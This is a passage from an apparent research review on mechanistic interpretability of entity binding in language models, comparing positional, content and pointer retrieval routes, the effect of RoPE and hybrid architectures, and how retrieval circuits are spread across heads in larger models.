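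Hybrids also make the stages easier to separate, because all retrieval by full attention happens in a few layers. The division may be less clear in a model that has full attention in every layer. Cheng and colleagues also found carrying and matching in ordinary transformers, but they did not run their restoration experiment on one. For ordinary transformers, the evidence that stored information is used to find an entry comes mainly from the exchanges in Gemma-2-2B and the earlier work on binding vectors.

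### How positional encoding changes the mix

In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) repeated the last-token experiment on 22 models, using 29 combinations of task and question and 20 groups per prompt. Thirteen of the models encode position the same way in every layer, using rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate queries and keys according to position. The other nine vary the encoding between layers, and some of them omit it from certain layers.

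The researchers divided the number of positional answers by the number of content and pointer answers combined. This ratio was at least 0.59 in all the models with uniform RoPE and at most 0.53 in all the others. It ranged from 0.28 for Gemma-4 2B to 1.85 for Qwen2.5-72B. The gap between the groups is narrow, it does not appear in every task, and the models differ in much besides their positional encoding. In most of the models, 15 to 40 per cent of answers fit none of the three routes.

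A controlled comparison gives better evidence about the cause. It used three models with 665 million parameters and the same training settings, which the researchers tested on the task with objects in boxes:

| Model | Positional | Content | Pointer | Order readable by probe | Object readable by probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE and full attention in every layer | 17.6% | 56.6% | 1.6% | 94.8% | 99.0% |
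| Half the layers see only 128 tokens | 19.4% | 46.6% | 2.1% | 91.6% | 98.8% |
| Same, with no RoPE in the full-attention layers | 10.0% | 68.6% | 1.4% | 82.7% | 99.4% |

Limiting how much context half the layers could attend to did not make the model rely more on content, but also removing RoPE from the other half did. Probes on the activations at each box's letter decoded the object equally well in all three models, but decoded the letter's place in the list less well in the third. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that such a model relies more on content because it cannot form precise ordering IDs. The probe results are consistent with this but do not test it causally. All three models used content far more than position, so the task matters at least as much as the encoding.

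The change helps on some tasks and hurts on others. In one test, the prompt contained four keys of four words each, and the model had to return the value of one key. When the keys shared no words, the first model scored 97.0 per cent and the third 88.2. When they shared two words, the scores fell to 84.6 and 57.4. This resembles the problem with half-matching distractors, since each shared word makes the wrong keys better matches. When the task was to return several values for one key, the third model did much better (80.8 against 35.0 per cent). The mix of routes cannot be the only reason for these differences, because the second model also did worse than the first on similar keys, although it relied less on content.

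Enouen and Galhotra also tested three hybrids with recurrent layers. Qwen3.5-4B had a ratio of 0.72, similar to that of a model with uniform RoPE. In Granite-4.0-H 1B and RecurrentGemma 2B, nearly half of the answers fitted none of the routes, so these models may find entries another way.

### How closely language models resemble the small circuit

The entity-binding model appears to search only by content. The relocation experiment does not quite prove this, because the moved vector may also have carried traces of the fact's place in the prompt. The model's depth is stronger evidence. To search by place, the model would have to find the queried entity among the facts, bring that entity's place to the question mark, and match it with a place stored at a comma. These steps seem to require three layers, and a direct pointer needs an extra lookup for the same reason. The two-layer model may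 therefore have had no alternative to searching by content, so this result is weak evidence of what a deeper model would learn.

The separation into two stages is well supported in language models. In Gemma-2-2B, researchers redirected the answer by changing either the stored information or the vector used to look it up. In the Qwen3.5 family, one experiment repaired retrieval through the stored key and another redirected it through the query, but the two experiments used models of different sizes.

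There is no comparable evidence that addresses are additive. Feng and Steinhardt showed that a value and its label combine by addition, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues added the effects of three routes on the logits. Neither result shows whether an address describing two things, such as an entity and a relation, is the sum of two parts. Some tasks in *Mixing Mechanisms* would allow a test, because their questions name two entities, as in "What music did Mary play on the guitar?" One could average the stored activations for each combination of person and instrument and fit a sum, as the team did for the address head. A good fit would mean more here than in the small model, which has no MLPs.

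We also can't expect each stage to depend on a single head. In small pretrained models, including ordinary transformers, Cheng and colleagues found that the same head had the largest effect on both matching and copying in all eight cases they compared. But in Qwen3.5-9B, removing the block that builds the reader's query only halved the correct answer's lead, because later attention layers also retrieved the value. In Qwen3.5-27B, Zeng and colleagues had to transplant five blocks together to redirect 98 per cent of answers, but removing all five left accuracy at 100 per cent. We could therefore miss the circuit completely if we removed one head at a time from a model of that size.
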